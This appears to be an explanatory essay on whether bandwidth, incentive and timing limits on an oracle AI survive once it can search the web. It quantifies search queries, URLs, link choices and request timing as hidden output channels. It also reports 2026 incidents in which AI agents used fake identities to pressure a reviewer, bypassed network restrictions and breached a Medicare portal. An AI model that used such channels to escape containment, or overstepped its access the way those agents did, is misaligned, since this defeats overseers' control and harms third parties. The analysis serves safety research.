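# Do limits on an oracle AI's answers still work when it can search the web?

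## What is an oracle AI, and what do limits on its answers promise?

An oracle AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. It doesn't move money, run machines or contact anyone on its own, and people decide what to do with its answers. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined various ways of controlling such a system and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design.

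An oracle AI is attractive because it would let people use a very capable mind without giving it any power to act. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions that researchers could use an oracle to work on the safety of more independent AI systems, because the oracle itself can influence the world only through its user.

Since then researchers have designed several ways to limit the length, form or timing of an oracle's answers so that it cannot use them to gain influence. These designs treat the answer as the only thing that leaves the system, but an oracle that searches the web also sends out a request with each search. Whether the limits still work then depends on exactly what they promise.

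### How an answer can do harm

An oracle has some power over people because they act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways a sufficiently skilled system might get its controllers to give it more control: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose subtle effects on the world lead to its release. As evidence, the paper cites informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, the supervisor, to let it out. The oracle player won surprisingly often. The paper also notes that news aggregators already steer their users by feeding them stories that fit what they believe. Both pieces of evidence are weak. The games pitted people against people, and the paper gives no figures for them, while a news feed that flatters its readers is very different from a system that plans. But the worry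 doesn't depend on much evidence, because a system far better than people at predicting people might also be good at choosing words that move them.

Early proposals for control were rules of thumb. A designer could restrict the oracle to "yes" and "no", or reset it after each question so that it could not manipulate the same user over many answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* also noted that little work had translated such ideas into the terms of modern AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, from the same year, does some of that work.

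### A model in which the oracle always escapes

Their starting point is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a chooser that moves between states and collects rewards. (A reward is a number that scores what the system does, and the system acts to make its expected total as large as possible.) This one is about as small as such models get. The oracle begins in a start state, just after a person has put a question to it. It then picks one output from the set

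$$\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}.$$

Each of the outputs $o_1$ to $o_n$ leads to an end state and some ordinary reward. The output $e$ leads to the oracle's release, and release pays the highest reward there is:

$$R(e) > R(o_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A system that maximises reward picks $e$. That step is the whole derivation, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. The two that matter are that at least one possible output would eventually lead to release and that the oracle can find it. Armstrong and O'Rourke made both deliberately. They treated the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent because nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily an answer can manipulate a person, and because a design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones.

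The first assumption is more plausible the more an oracle is allowed to say. It looks far-fetched if the oracle can only answer "yes" or "no". But if the oracle can write a page of free text, the number of possible outputs is enormous, and we can't safely assume that none of them could talk a tired supervisor into a mistake.

The model is about a system that uses its answers to get something for itself, and the designs that grew out of it mostly are too. It doesn't cover harms such as a correct recipe for a poison, which may do great damage without bringing the oracle any reward or freedom.

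### Capacity, incentive and timing

A designer can prevent the escape by removing $e$ from the set of possible outputs, by arranging the rewards so that the oracle no longer gains by choosing $e$, or by making sure that the effects of $e$ come after the rewards are final. Each method gives a different kind of guarantee.

Under a *capacity* guarantee, too little information gets out to do harm. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a list of 32 permitted answers at most five. A reply of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and the space, has $27^{1000}$ possible forms and could carry up to about 4,755 bits. Ordinary English uses only a small fraction of those forms, but still far more than 32. If a hospital asks an oracle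 whether a scan shows a tumour, and the oracle can only light up a "yes" or a "no", it can still lie. But one bit is too little to carry a threat, a bribe or a set of instructions, whatever the oracle's aims.

Limiting how much information an oracle's answer can carry is attractive because the limit on any single answer holds without any assumption about the system's goals. But it makes the oracle much less useful, and somebody has to judge which short answers are safe, since even one bit can steer a decision if the question was "Shall we release you?"

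An *incentive* guarantee lets the oracle say a great deal but removes its reason to say anything manipulative. For example, a wheat-price forecaster might be paid only for forecasts that stay sealed until the harvest is in. Traders never read those forecasts, so the forecaster earns nothing by slanting one to move the market and does best by being accurate. Similarly, the oracle gets a reward only in occasional, randomly chosen cases in which nobody reads its answer. Armstrong's forum post *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such systems, describes the reward as non-trivial only in worlds where humans do not see the answer.

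A *timing* guarantee lets the oracle's words influence people, but too late for the influence to be worth anything to it. This needs the notion of an episode, the period within which the system earns reward and beyond which, by assumption, it cares about nothing. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, gave it a precise form. An episode has $m$ steps, each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and at the start of the episode the system chooses its behaviour to maximise

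$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{m-1}\right],$$

the expected sum over that episode alone. Nothing that happens after step $m-1$ appears in the formula. So picture an oracle that writes a research plan for an operator who sits with it in a sealed room, where the operator must finish grading before the door opens. The plan might go on to sway a whole ministry, but by then the grade is final, and swaying the ministry adds nothing to it.

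The three overlap in practice. The low-bandwidth oracle has limited capacity because it must choose from a short approved list, but Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that its reward is episodic too. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Ten yes-or-no answers carry ten bits in total, and a system whose reward spans all ten can plan how to use them together.

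A reader objected to the assumption about episodes almost at once, in the comments under *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work. The reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the escape message. Sooner or later somebody reads one, and the oracle collects its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that "sooner or later" doesn't matter to an oracle with episodic reward, because its episode is over before anyone reads the message. The reader asked whether this just assumes that the AI will play nice. Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can define one that stops at the end of the episode, and can train the system in the same way.

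This seems to me to be only half an answer, and the report's reader should hold on to the other half.

Ending the reward when an episode ends does not by itself ensure that training will find a system that cares only about that episode. A commenter under *Contest* asked for arguments that training will find a model with the desired property, instead of arguments that the property would earn the most reward. Guarantees based on incentives or timing need such an argument, but a limit on how much information a single answer can carry does not.

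### The answer as the only way out

All three guarantees assume that the answer is the system's only output channel, meaning the only route by which something the system chooses can affect anything outside it. If there is another channel, a cap on the answer doesn't cap the total information that gets out, hiding the answer doesn't remove all of the oracle's influence, and holding the answer back until the grading is over doesn't delay all of that influence.

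In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle as a confined, or "boxed", system that answers questions over a single output channel. They then argue that a problem remains "even assuming the boxing is perfect", by which they mean that the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They grant this premise to show that manipulation would still be possible, but the designs that follow also assume it. In the escape model, the oracle makes one choice per question, and there is no state in which the oracle has sent something out and is waiting for a reply.

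Cohen and colleagues try to build what the 2017 paper assumes. Their computer is disconnected from the outside world, and the room is meant to let no information out while its door is closed. The operator types in everything the system reads. This matters for web search because a system gains no new output channel by reading a document that somebody else chose and brought in, but it does gain one if it chooses what to request and the request crosses the boundary.

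### One question through a system that searches

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, it may send another provider a more specific query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025".

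The researcher never typed "CHS-114". The system reworded the question to make its first query, then wrote the second based on the first one's results. A query can also include other information. For example, if a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

Search tools can also let a model open pages, which OpenAI's developer documentation lists as a separate action from searching. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models describes much the same loop: the model decides when to search, Anthropic's software runs the search and returns the results, and this can happen many times before the final response. With a page request added, the CCR8 example follows this path.

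| Step | What happens | Does something the system chose leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The researcher's text comes in | No |
| First query | The system words a query and a search partner receives it | Yes |
| Results | Text from the search partner comes in | No |
| Second query | The system words a new query, using what it has just read | Yes |
| Page request | The system picks a page and its software asks an outside server for it | Yes |
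| Page | The text of the page comes in | No |
| Answer | The system writes its reply and the researcher reads it | Yes |

Four things leave the system, and the oracle designs account for the last one. If the software takes the page from a copy stored inside the system's boundary, no request reaches an outside server at that step, but the two queries in OpenAI's example do go to outside companies.

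ChatGPT never had an oracle's guarantee, so none of this shows that it has broken one. Today's assistants write free text instead of choosing from a short list, many people routinely read their answers, and no sealed room holds those answers until they have been graded. OpenAI offers web search on its free and paid plans, and even to people who have not signed in. The guarantees belong to proposed designs, and the question is what those designs would need if their builders added a search tool.

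Suppose a builder lets an oracle search the web but allows it to answer the researcher only with "yes" or "no". The researcher might ask whether any drug that targets CCR8 has reached a late-stage trial. The reply carries at most one bit, as the capacity guarantee requires. But before it replies, the oracle writes two search queries and chooses a page, and the limit on the reply does not apply to any of these.

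## How much information leaves the system when it searches and opens pages?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a single 100-character search query can carry up to 600 bits. Each further query and each page the system opens add to the total.

These figures are upper limits on what a system could send, not measurements of what any system does send. Most of a typical query follows from the user's question. If an assistant copied the question word for word into a search box, the search company might learn a lot about the user, but none of that information would come from the assistant, because it would have chosen nothing. A capacity guarantee still has to rest on the upper limit, because we can't tell from records of today's assistants what a system with a reason to send more would do.

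### Reading a page means sending a request

Searching and opening pages are ways of reading, so it may seem odd to count the information they send out. The web's technical vocabulary adds to that impression. Software fetches pages through HTTP, the rules computers use to request and deliver web pages. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, classes GET, the ordinary page request, as "safe" and describes safe requests as essentially read-only.

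A request is safe in this sense if the client, the software that sends it, neither requests nor expects a change on the server. A safe request can still cause changes. Most servers add a line to an access log after every response, and Fielding points out that the request counts as safe even if the log fills up and the server fails. A click on an advertisement is also a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the client isn't accountable for these effects because it didn't request them.

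A client that sends only safe requests also depends on site owners having set up their servers properly. Some software for editing websites uses addresses such as "page?do=delete", where requesting the address would be enough to delete the page. Fielding requires the owner to disable such an action for safe requests, because otherwise a program that follows every link to build a search index would delete pages as it went.

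We can count the bits that leave the system from its requests alone, because a server must receive a page's address before it can return the right page. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, also notes that servers may log safe requests or keep statistics on them. How much information a request can carry doesn't depend on who reads those records.

### The words of a query

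Take an alphabet of 64 symbols: the 26 letters in lower case and in capitals, the ten digits, a space and a hyphen. Each character is then a choice among 64 options and carries at most 6 bits. A query of 100 characters carries at most

$$\log_2 64^{100} = 100 \times 6 = 600 \text{ bits}.$$

The numbers of options multiply across queries, so the bits add up. Fifty such queries carry up to 30,000 bits. Shorter queries carry less. The two in OpenAI's example of the biotech researcher, "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and "CHS-114 conference 2025", use only characters from this alphabet. They have 40 and 23 characters, so together they carry at most 378 bits.

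But almost all of the $2^{600}$ possible strings are gibberish. If a filter let through only queries that read as ordinary English, how much information could a query still carry?

Researchers usually measure how much information English text carries by testing how well people can guess the next letter. After "immunothera", nearly everyone would guess "p", so that letter adds almost no information. The mathematician Claude Shannon ran this test with human subjects, and *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his result as between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for sequences of 100 letters. It also lists later estimates, made by other methods, of 1.25 to 1.77 bits per character.

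In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's guessing game with language models instead of people. With 100 characters of context, their entropy estimates are within his range. On web text, the estimates keep decreasing slowly up to about 10,000 characters, because more preceding text makes the next letter easier to guess. Text written by a model seems to be about as predictable as text written by a person. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.74 bits per character for long prose by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose.

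One bit per character is a reasonable round estimate, which lowers the figure for a 100-character query from 600 bits to about 100. Fifty such queries would carry about 5,000 bits.

This lower figure is much less certain than the 600, and it is probably too low for search queries. The estimates are for letters with a fair amount of text before them, which the first letters of a query don't have. They also come from running text, and some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Scheibner and colleagues found poems much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia. A string of keywords leaves out the little words that are easiest to guess, so it probably carries more information per character than a sentence does.

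The 600 bits are an upper limit whatever words the system chooses, while the 100 bits are based on how people usually write. A system that picked unusual but readable queries could exceed 100 bits, and the excess would depend on how strict the filter was.

A fixed vocabulary again sets a firm limit on how much information a query can carry. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on a different problem in machine learning, allows 10 bits per word for Simplified Technical English, a controlled language for maintenance manuals, based on a vocabulary of 875 words. At that rate, six words carry at most 60 bits. A maintenance vocabulary has no word for CCR8, so the researcher would need a list made for biotechnology, and every term added to make the search useful would also raise the limit.

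### The address of a page

When a client opens a web address, it sends the text of that address to a server. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a person in London who asks where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT might offer a link to a car-search site whose address ends in "London", and opening that link reveals to the site where the person lives. If the site has one such page for each of 1,000 towns, the choice of town carries about 10 bits of information.

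Addresses can be far longer than that. Fielding recommends that all software sending or receiving them support addresses of at least 8,000 octets (one octet holds one plain character). At 6 bits per character, such an address could carry up to 48,000 bits, as much as 80 full-length queries. The real figure would be slightly lower because the start of the address has to name the server.

The address doesn't have to match a stored file either. Fielding says it is wrong to think of web addresses as names of files on a distant disk. A server may treat the address as input to a program that composes the page on the spot. Even if the server finds nothing to return, it has still received the request.

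Fielding also warns that when software builds an address from what a user typed into a form, the address may include sensitive details. He suggests putting those details in the body of a POST request, another kind of HTTP request. This helps keep them out of places where addresses get copied, but it doesn't reduce what leaves the client, because the server also receives the body.

So a system that is allowed to compose its own web addresses can send out more information in one page request than in dozens of searches. The maximum is much lower if the system can open only addresses that someone else has already published.

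### The choice of one link among several

An early research system worked under a restriction of that kind. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model couldn't type an address, but it could still send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link on the current page, scroll, search within the page or save a quotation.

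When the model follows one of ten links, its choice carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so fifty such choices carry at most about 166 bits. A page with 200 links would allow 7.6 bits per choice, so twenty times as many links only a little more than doubles the bits.

Even so, a single choice among ten links carries more than a yes-or-no answer.

Nakano and colleagues allowed their model up to 100 browsing actions per question. If it used all of them to choose among ten links, its choices would carry at most 332 bits. If it used them for 100-character searches, the searches could carry up to 60,000 bits. The researchers judged the risk from real-world side effects very low because the model could only search and follow existing links, and because its capabilities seemed far below what it would need to get around that restriction. This is a reasonable argument about what such requests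 could do in 2021. It doesn't settle how much information they could carry, because restricting the links doesn't restrict the text of the searches, which can carry far more.

### How many requests, and when

If a system can decide for itself whether to search, that decision can carry one bit before the system writes anything, as much as a yes-or-no answer. If it can send anywhere from 0 to 50 queries, there are 51 possibilities, so the number of queries alone can carry up to 5.7 bits.

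The timing of requests can carry more information. Suppose the pause between two requests lasts up to a minute and an outside server can measure it to the nearest second. Each pause then has 60 possible lengths and carries at most 5.9 bits, so the 49 pauses between 50 requests carry at most 289 bits.

That is generous, because a system rarely has full control over its own pace. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 14 million search requests from AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps by themselves). About 56 per cent of the pauses within a session lasted ten seconds or less, and 89 per cent under a minute. A pause may include delays from the network, from batching requests and from scheduling work on busy machines, as well as the model's computing time. If such delays meant that a server could only tell pauses apart in steps of ten seconds, six lengths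 would remain and the 49 pauses would carry about 127 bits.

The timing hardly matters when the system can send 30,000 bits of free text. It starts to matter once a designer has restricted the words and the addresses, because a system that chooses when to send 50 fixed queries could still convey far more than one bit.

### What current assistants send per answer

The round number of 50 queries is high for an ordinary chat and low for a long research task. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared several chat assistants and found a median of two queries per prompt for Claude and four for xAI's Grok. The largest numbers were well above ten. Queries contained far fewer words than the prompts behind them, so 100 characters is probably too long for many of them. In the main comparison, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one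 at a time. Sending queries together leaves an assistant fewer pauses to choose, and a query can't depend on the results of another in the same batch.

Research assistants search much more. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the developer documentation for a system that plans a search and writes a long report, a typical task might use about 80 search queries. A more thorough version, Deep Research Max, might use up to about 160. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and none may run for more than 60. These are rough estimates that Google, which runs the system, publishes to help customers predict their costs. The agent itself decides how much searching and reading a question needs, so it also chooses how many requests to make.

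The table applies the arithmetic to these figures, assuming 100 characters per query. The last column assumes that the system opens one of ten results after every search. All amounts except the number of searches are in bits.

| Assistant | Searches per answer | Queries in any 64 symbols, at most | Queries in ordinary English, roughly | Choices among ten links, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, median | 2 | 1,200 | 200 | 7 |
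| Grok, median | 4 | 2,400 | 400 | 13 |
| Gemini Deep Research, typical task | 80 | 48,000 | 8,000 | 266 |
| Gemini Deep Research Max, large task | 160 | 96,000 | 16,000 | 532 |

Presumably, most of this capacity goes unused because the queries are predictable from the question. Google still advises caution about asking the agent to summarise sensitive internal data while it can browse the web, and lists this risk under "exfiltration", the usual term for data leaking out of a protected place.

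The number of searches may also rise as models improve. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that among small open research agents, the larger model, with about 7 billion parameters, tended to make more search calls than the smaller ones, by as much as 265 per cent. This is only weak evidence, because models of that size are tiny by current standards and training also affects how often a model searches.

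Capping the number of searches would reduce the total only in proportion. A cap of 10 would cut the typical Deep Research task from 48,000 bits to 6,000. An oracle limited to one 100-character query per question could still send up to 600 bits before giving its one-bit answer.

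## Who receives a query, and can it change anything?

A search query works as an output channel only if the oracle's choice of words changes something at the receiving end. If the oracle sends 600 bits to a server that finds some pages, returns them and keeps no record, the bits have left the system but have had no effect.

A query could get a response from the companies that run the search, the automated systems that place adverts and rank pages, the owners of sites that appear in the results, and anyone who later reads the traces it leaves. Most of them probably respond weakly, if at all. But in 2025 some site owners received text that nobody had meant to send them.

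### The companies that run the search

A single query can pass through several companies. An article in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication on search marketing, describes ChatGPT as drawing on outside search engines as well as OpenAI's own index of web pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) relayed a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI got some Google results through SerpApi, a firm that uses software to collect data from web pages. SerpApi's website listed OpenAI as a customer as late as May 2024, but the company later removed the name. If the report is right, when a user asks about last night's football, the query the assistant writes could reach both SerpApi and Google, though the user never dealt with either.

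A search company might use the queries it receives to suggest searches to other people, sell adverts or judge which pages are popular. Its software would then respond to the oracle's words without anyone reading them. One query would have little effect among everyone else's, but thousands of copies might have more. It is an open question whether searches by AI systems have ever affected adverts or rankings, and the cases below don't settle it.

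### Private prompts in strangers' statistics

Google Search Console shows site owners which Google searches brought up their pages. The entries are usually a few words long. In September 2025, some owners began to find much longer ones that looked like requests to a chatbot, often about personal problems or work. Jason Packer, founder of the analytics firm Quantable, counted about 200 of them, according to heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*.

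The technology news site TechSpot reports that Packer and Slobodan Manić, a web optimisation consultant, spent weeks reproducing the problem. Their main clue was that the entries began with the address of an OpenAI web page about ChatGPT. They tested different inputs and found a version of ChatGPT's prompt box with a setting that made the assistant search the web almost every time. A bug in that box apparently attached the page's address to the user's words, and the whole string went to Google as a search. Google split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt". Sites that ranked highly for those words appeared in the results, so their owners saw the user's prompt in their search traffic.

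Packer also argued that ChatGPT must have been searching Google directly, because a private data connection would have left no entries in Search Console. BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places* notes that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied scraping Google. The company told the news site Ars Technica that it had fixed an error that temporarily affected how it routed a small number of search queries. After that statement, Packer assumed that the software meant to reduce a prompt to a few search terms had passed on the whole prompt instead.

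OpenAI didn't say how many queries were involved, at a time when ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users. Packer and Manić couldn't tell whether the fix stopped every leak of this kind or only the one tied to that address. Packer thought there were strong signs that the entries were ChatGPT prompts, but he didn't claim to be completely certain.

Even if they were, the case isn't evidence about a system that picks its words to influence someone, because users wrote the words. But it does show that a search can reach people whose sites the system never opened. The owners saw the text because Google had listed their pages in its results. So a rule that lets an oracle search but not open pages would not keep its words from site owners.

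The leak also seems to have been an accident, and outsiders reported it first. To list everyone who receives an oracle's queries, a builder would have to know what several other companies do with them.

### Conversations with Google's AI search

In early August 2026, search marketer Anastasia Kourou found entries such as "Yes." and "Yes go on." in her Search Console report. She asked Google's John Mueller whether the tool was recording what people say to AI. He confirmed that it was, according to marketer Suganthan Mohanadasan's Search Engine Journal article, *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console*.

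This time, messages reached site owners without a bug. Google's AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search, treats each message as a new search. If a page appears in the reply, its owner's statistics record the message that prompted it, even if that message was only "yes". Mohanadasan's site had an average position of 4.5 for the search "yes", which would be absurd on an ordinary results page but makes sense if his link appeared in a chatbot's answer.

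The mechanism is fairly well established, since both Google's documentation and Mueller's reply support Mohanadasan's account. How much text gets through this way is far less certain. His figures come from one site, and he runs an agency that sells services for AI search. Over 16 months he found 1,127 queries that looked like pieces of conversation, automated prompts or pasted text. They accounted for 20,300 appearances of his pages in search results, compared with millions of ordinary ones. He sorted the queries using a list of text patterns, which can't establish who sent a query or why.

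Some of them clearly came from software. One automated prompt about the weather in Dubai ran about 2,160 times over five days in July, and each time Google's results included Mohanadasan's article about ChatGPT. He never found out who sent it. This is the closest of these examples to an oracle's query, because a program sent text to a search engine and a stranger read it. But a person had presumably written the prompt as a template, so it isn't evidence of what a system would send if it wrote its own queries.

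Google hides rare queries from site owners. In 59 days of Mohanadasan's data, 57.7 per cent of appearances came with no query text, and many of an oracle's unusual queries would probably be hidden too. But his report also showed the query "you didnt give me the link", a user's complaint to an assistant, even though it had brought up his site only once. An oracle's builder couldn't rely on this filter, because Google runs it for its own purposes and could change it.

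### From an entry to a changed page

Site owners read these reports partly to decide what to change. Mohanadasan saw the query "what about resend?" listed for his article on the cost of running a newsletter. He took it to mean that readers wanted a comparison with Resend, an email service, and advises owners to write the missing section in such cases. If an owner does, the query has changed a page that other people and AI systems may then read.

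A query has little influence by this route. The owner has to notice one query among thousands, assume it reflects what a reader wants, and act on it, and even then the result is only a paragraph about email software. Mohanadasan also recommends ignoring queries that look automated when deciding what to write.

A large number of queries could have an effect even if nobody read them. Search analysts had seen a pattern in Search Console charts in which pages appeared in more searches but got fewer clicks. Packer and Manić suspected that long queries from OpenAI's systems had contributed to this pattern, though the link remains unconfirmed. A site owner who trusted such a chart might rewrite pages that had nothing wrong with them.

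Ordinary users' searches can have all these effects too, and that seems harmless. An oracle would differ in its reason for searching. Someone who asks about Resend wants to know about Resend, but a capable system that stood to gain from a changed page might choose its queries to change it. There is no sign of such a system in either Search Console case.

### Why the risk looked small in 2021

Nakano and colleagues considered a much more direct side effect when they built WebGPT. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if nobody who demonstrated browsing for the model had ever done this, the model might discover it by chance during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Training would then probably reinforce it.

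WebGPT had no access to forms. It could use the web only through searches and existing links, which was one reason the researchers judged the risk "very low". But they wrote that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with its capabilities, even during training. One measure they suggested was tests to help catch a model early if it began to exploit its access.

The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question, and a scoring model picked the answer to keep. By then, WebGPT had already sent the search requests for every attempt. This matters for any oracle that searches, because discarding an answer doesn't undo the searches made to produce it.

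The argument from restricted tools is still fairly strong. An oracle with only WebGPT's tools has no direct way to open an account, post a comment or pay anyone. Its queries mostly reach machines that use them to find pages. To do harm, it would have to shift a ranking or influence a site owner through a table of statistics, and it could only find out whether this had worked by searching again later. But the argument assumes that the system is confined to those tools, and WebGPT was probably too weak to test that assumption.

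### Agents on the live internet

Far more capable systems had live internet access in 2026. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran two cyber security challenges 122 times in total with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. One agent also left messages and materials on a public site, where later agents found and used them, so other AI systems can read what a request leaves behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance.

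Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These proportions may not hold in other settings. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs the prompt mistakenly implied that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

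AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the task, and had not expected them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Five years earlier, Nakano and colleagues had asked for a burden of proof that rises with capability.

### A look-up on a Medicare portal

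Another incident began with a task much closer to an oracle's ordinary work. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent was researching public medical spending in Australia and visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Researchers use the portal to get aggregate figures.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent's access to certain information, but the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that, according to the authorities, the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

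OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend. It described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government also examined possible visits to three other Australian sites, which Marles said appeared entirely normal and had involved only public information. So even in this case, most of the known visits seem to have been plain look-ups.

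The agent entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI became aware of it in August, during a review launched partly because of its agents' July attack on the company Hugging Face, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. An oracle's builder therefore can't conclude that a query had no effect on a site just because the site's owner hasn't reported a problem.

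### What those agents could do that a search tool can't

AISI's agents could do more than search the web. They worked on virtual machines, which are simulated computers, with open internet access, and could download tools, create accounts and post on public sites. Public reports of the Medicare case give few details of that agent's tools, but if it wrote files to a server, it could also do more than search. A system that could only run searches and follow existing links would probably have got no further after the portal refused its request, because a non-public file is unlikely to have a public link.

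This makes both incidents weak evidence that an oracle limited to search would do harm. They are stronger evidence against the other reason for confidence in 2021, WebGPT's limited capabilities. The agents also did not need a hostile aim. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the task it had set, and OpenAI's agent was looking for statistics.

According to the AISI report, no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. But one did get around some of the network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project.

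A builder who wants to rely on WebGPT's restriction today would have to enforce it in software that the model can't change. That software would pass search text to a search engine, open only links that other people had already published, and refuse everything else. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. But even if the restriction held perfectly, the oracle would still choose its search text, which would reach the search company and perhaps the owners of sites in the results.

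## Does a limit on answer length or choice survive?

A limit that covers only the answer stops working once the oracle can search the web. The low-bandwidth oracle is meant to be safe because it has too few possible answers to express anything dangerous, but each request it sends multiplies the number of messages it can express. A limit on everything the oracle sends could still work, though it would allow very little searching.

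### A short list instead of a short text

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, modelled the risk of manipulation as a problem about a secret key. A user, Alice, asks the oracle questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every answer. The oracle knows a key, $K$, and earns the highest possible reward if Eve learns it. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to let the oracle out, and Eve stands for Alice after she has heard that argument. Persuasion is hard to model, but a longer argument has a better chance of working, so Armstrong treated $K$ as a message of some minimum length, which Alice doesn't know.

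The obvious rule, keeping every answer shorter than $K$, leaves room for almost no useful free text when the limit is tight. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, 20 bits are enough for only three characters, and most three-character strings mean nothing.

Armstrong's solution is for Alice to write a list $L$ of permitted answers, from which the oracle picks one. The entries can be as long as she likes, because she wrote them and the oracle contributes only the choice. Twenty bits are enough to choose among about a million entries. If $|L|$ is the number of entries and $|K|$ is the length of the key in bits, the list must satisfy

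$$|L| \ll 2^{|K|}.$$

Suppose the key is 20 bits long, so there are 1,048,576 possible keys. An oracle that picks one of 32 answers sends at most 5 bits, which leaves Eve with 32,768 possible keys. Armstrong assumes she needs to be almost certain of the key, so the answer is no use to her. This holds even if the oracle lies and uses all 32 answers as code words.

Alice still has to estimate $|K|$. Armstrong notes that it could be very small if the box has a flaw the oracle can exploit, or huge if the oracle must convince a large group of sceptics who each have a veto.

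### How the oracle earns its reward

Alice defines her question mainly through the reward. If she wants to know which company's shares will do best this year, $L$ is a list of companies. At the end of the year she ranks them by performance and pays the oracle according to the rank $r(o)$ of the company $o$ that it named:

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

With five companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the last. If Alice cares mostly about first place, she can set the reward to $1/r(o)$ instead, so that naming the second best gets half the reward of naming the best.

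The reward can also depend on Alice's own judgement. She might list a thousand research projects, fund the one the oracle picks along with another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its pick does better. A choice among a thousand projects carries about 10 bits. *Contest* has a similar example with a million projects, where the choice would carry nearly 20 bits.

### Questions whose best answer stays the same

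Alice reads the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can change the outcome it predicts. If she tells other investors which company the oracle named, they may buy its shares and push up the price. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top answer preserving". Write $\phi$ for the case in which the oracle gives no answer. The top answer in that case is

$$o^{*} = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o') \mid \phi],$$

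the entry with the highest expected reward if nobody hears anything. The question is top answer preserving if $o^{*}$ also maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid o]$, the expected reward of each entry once the oracle has announced it.

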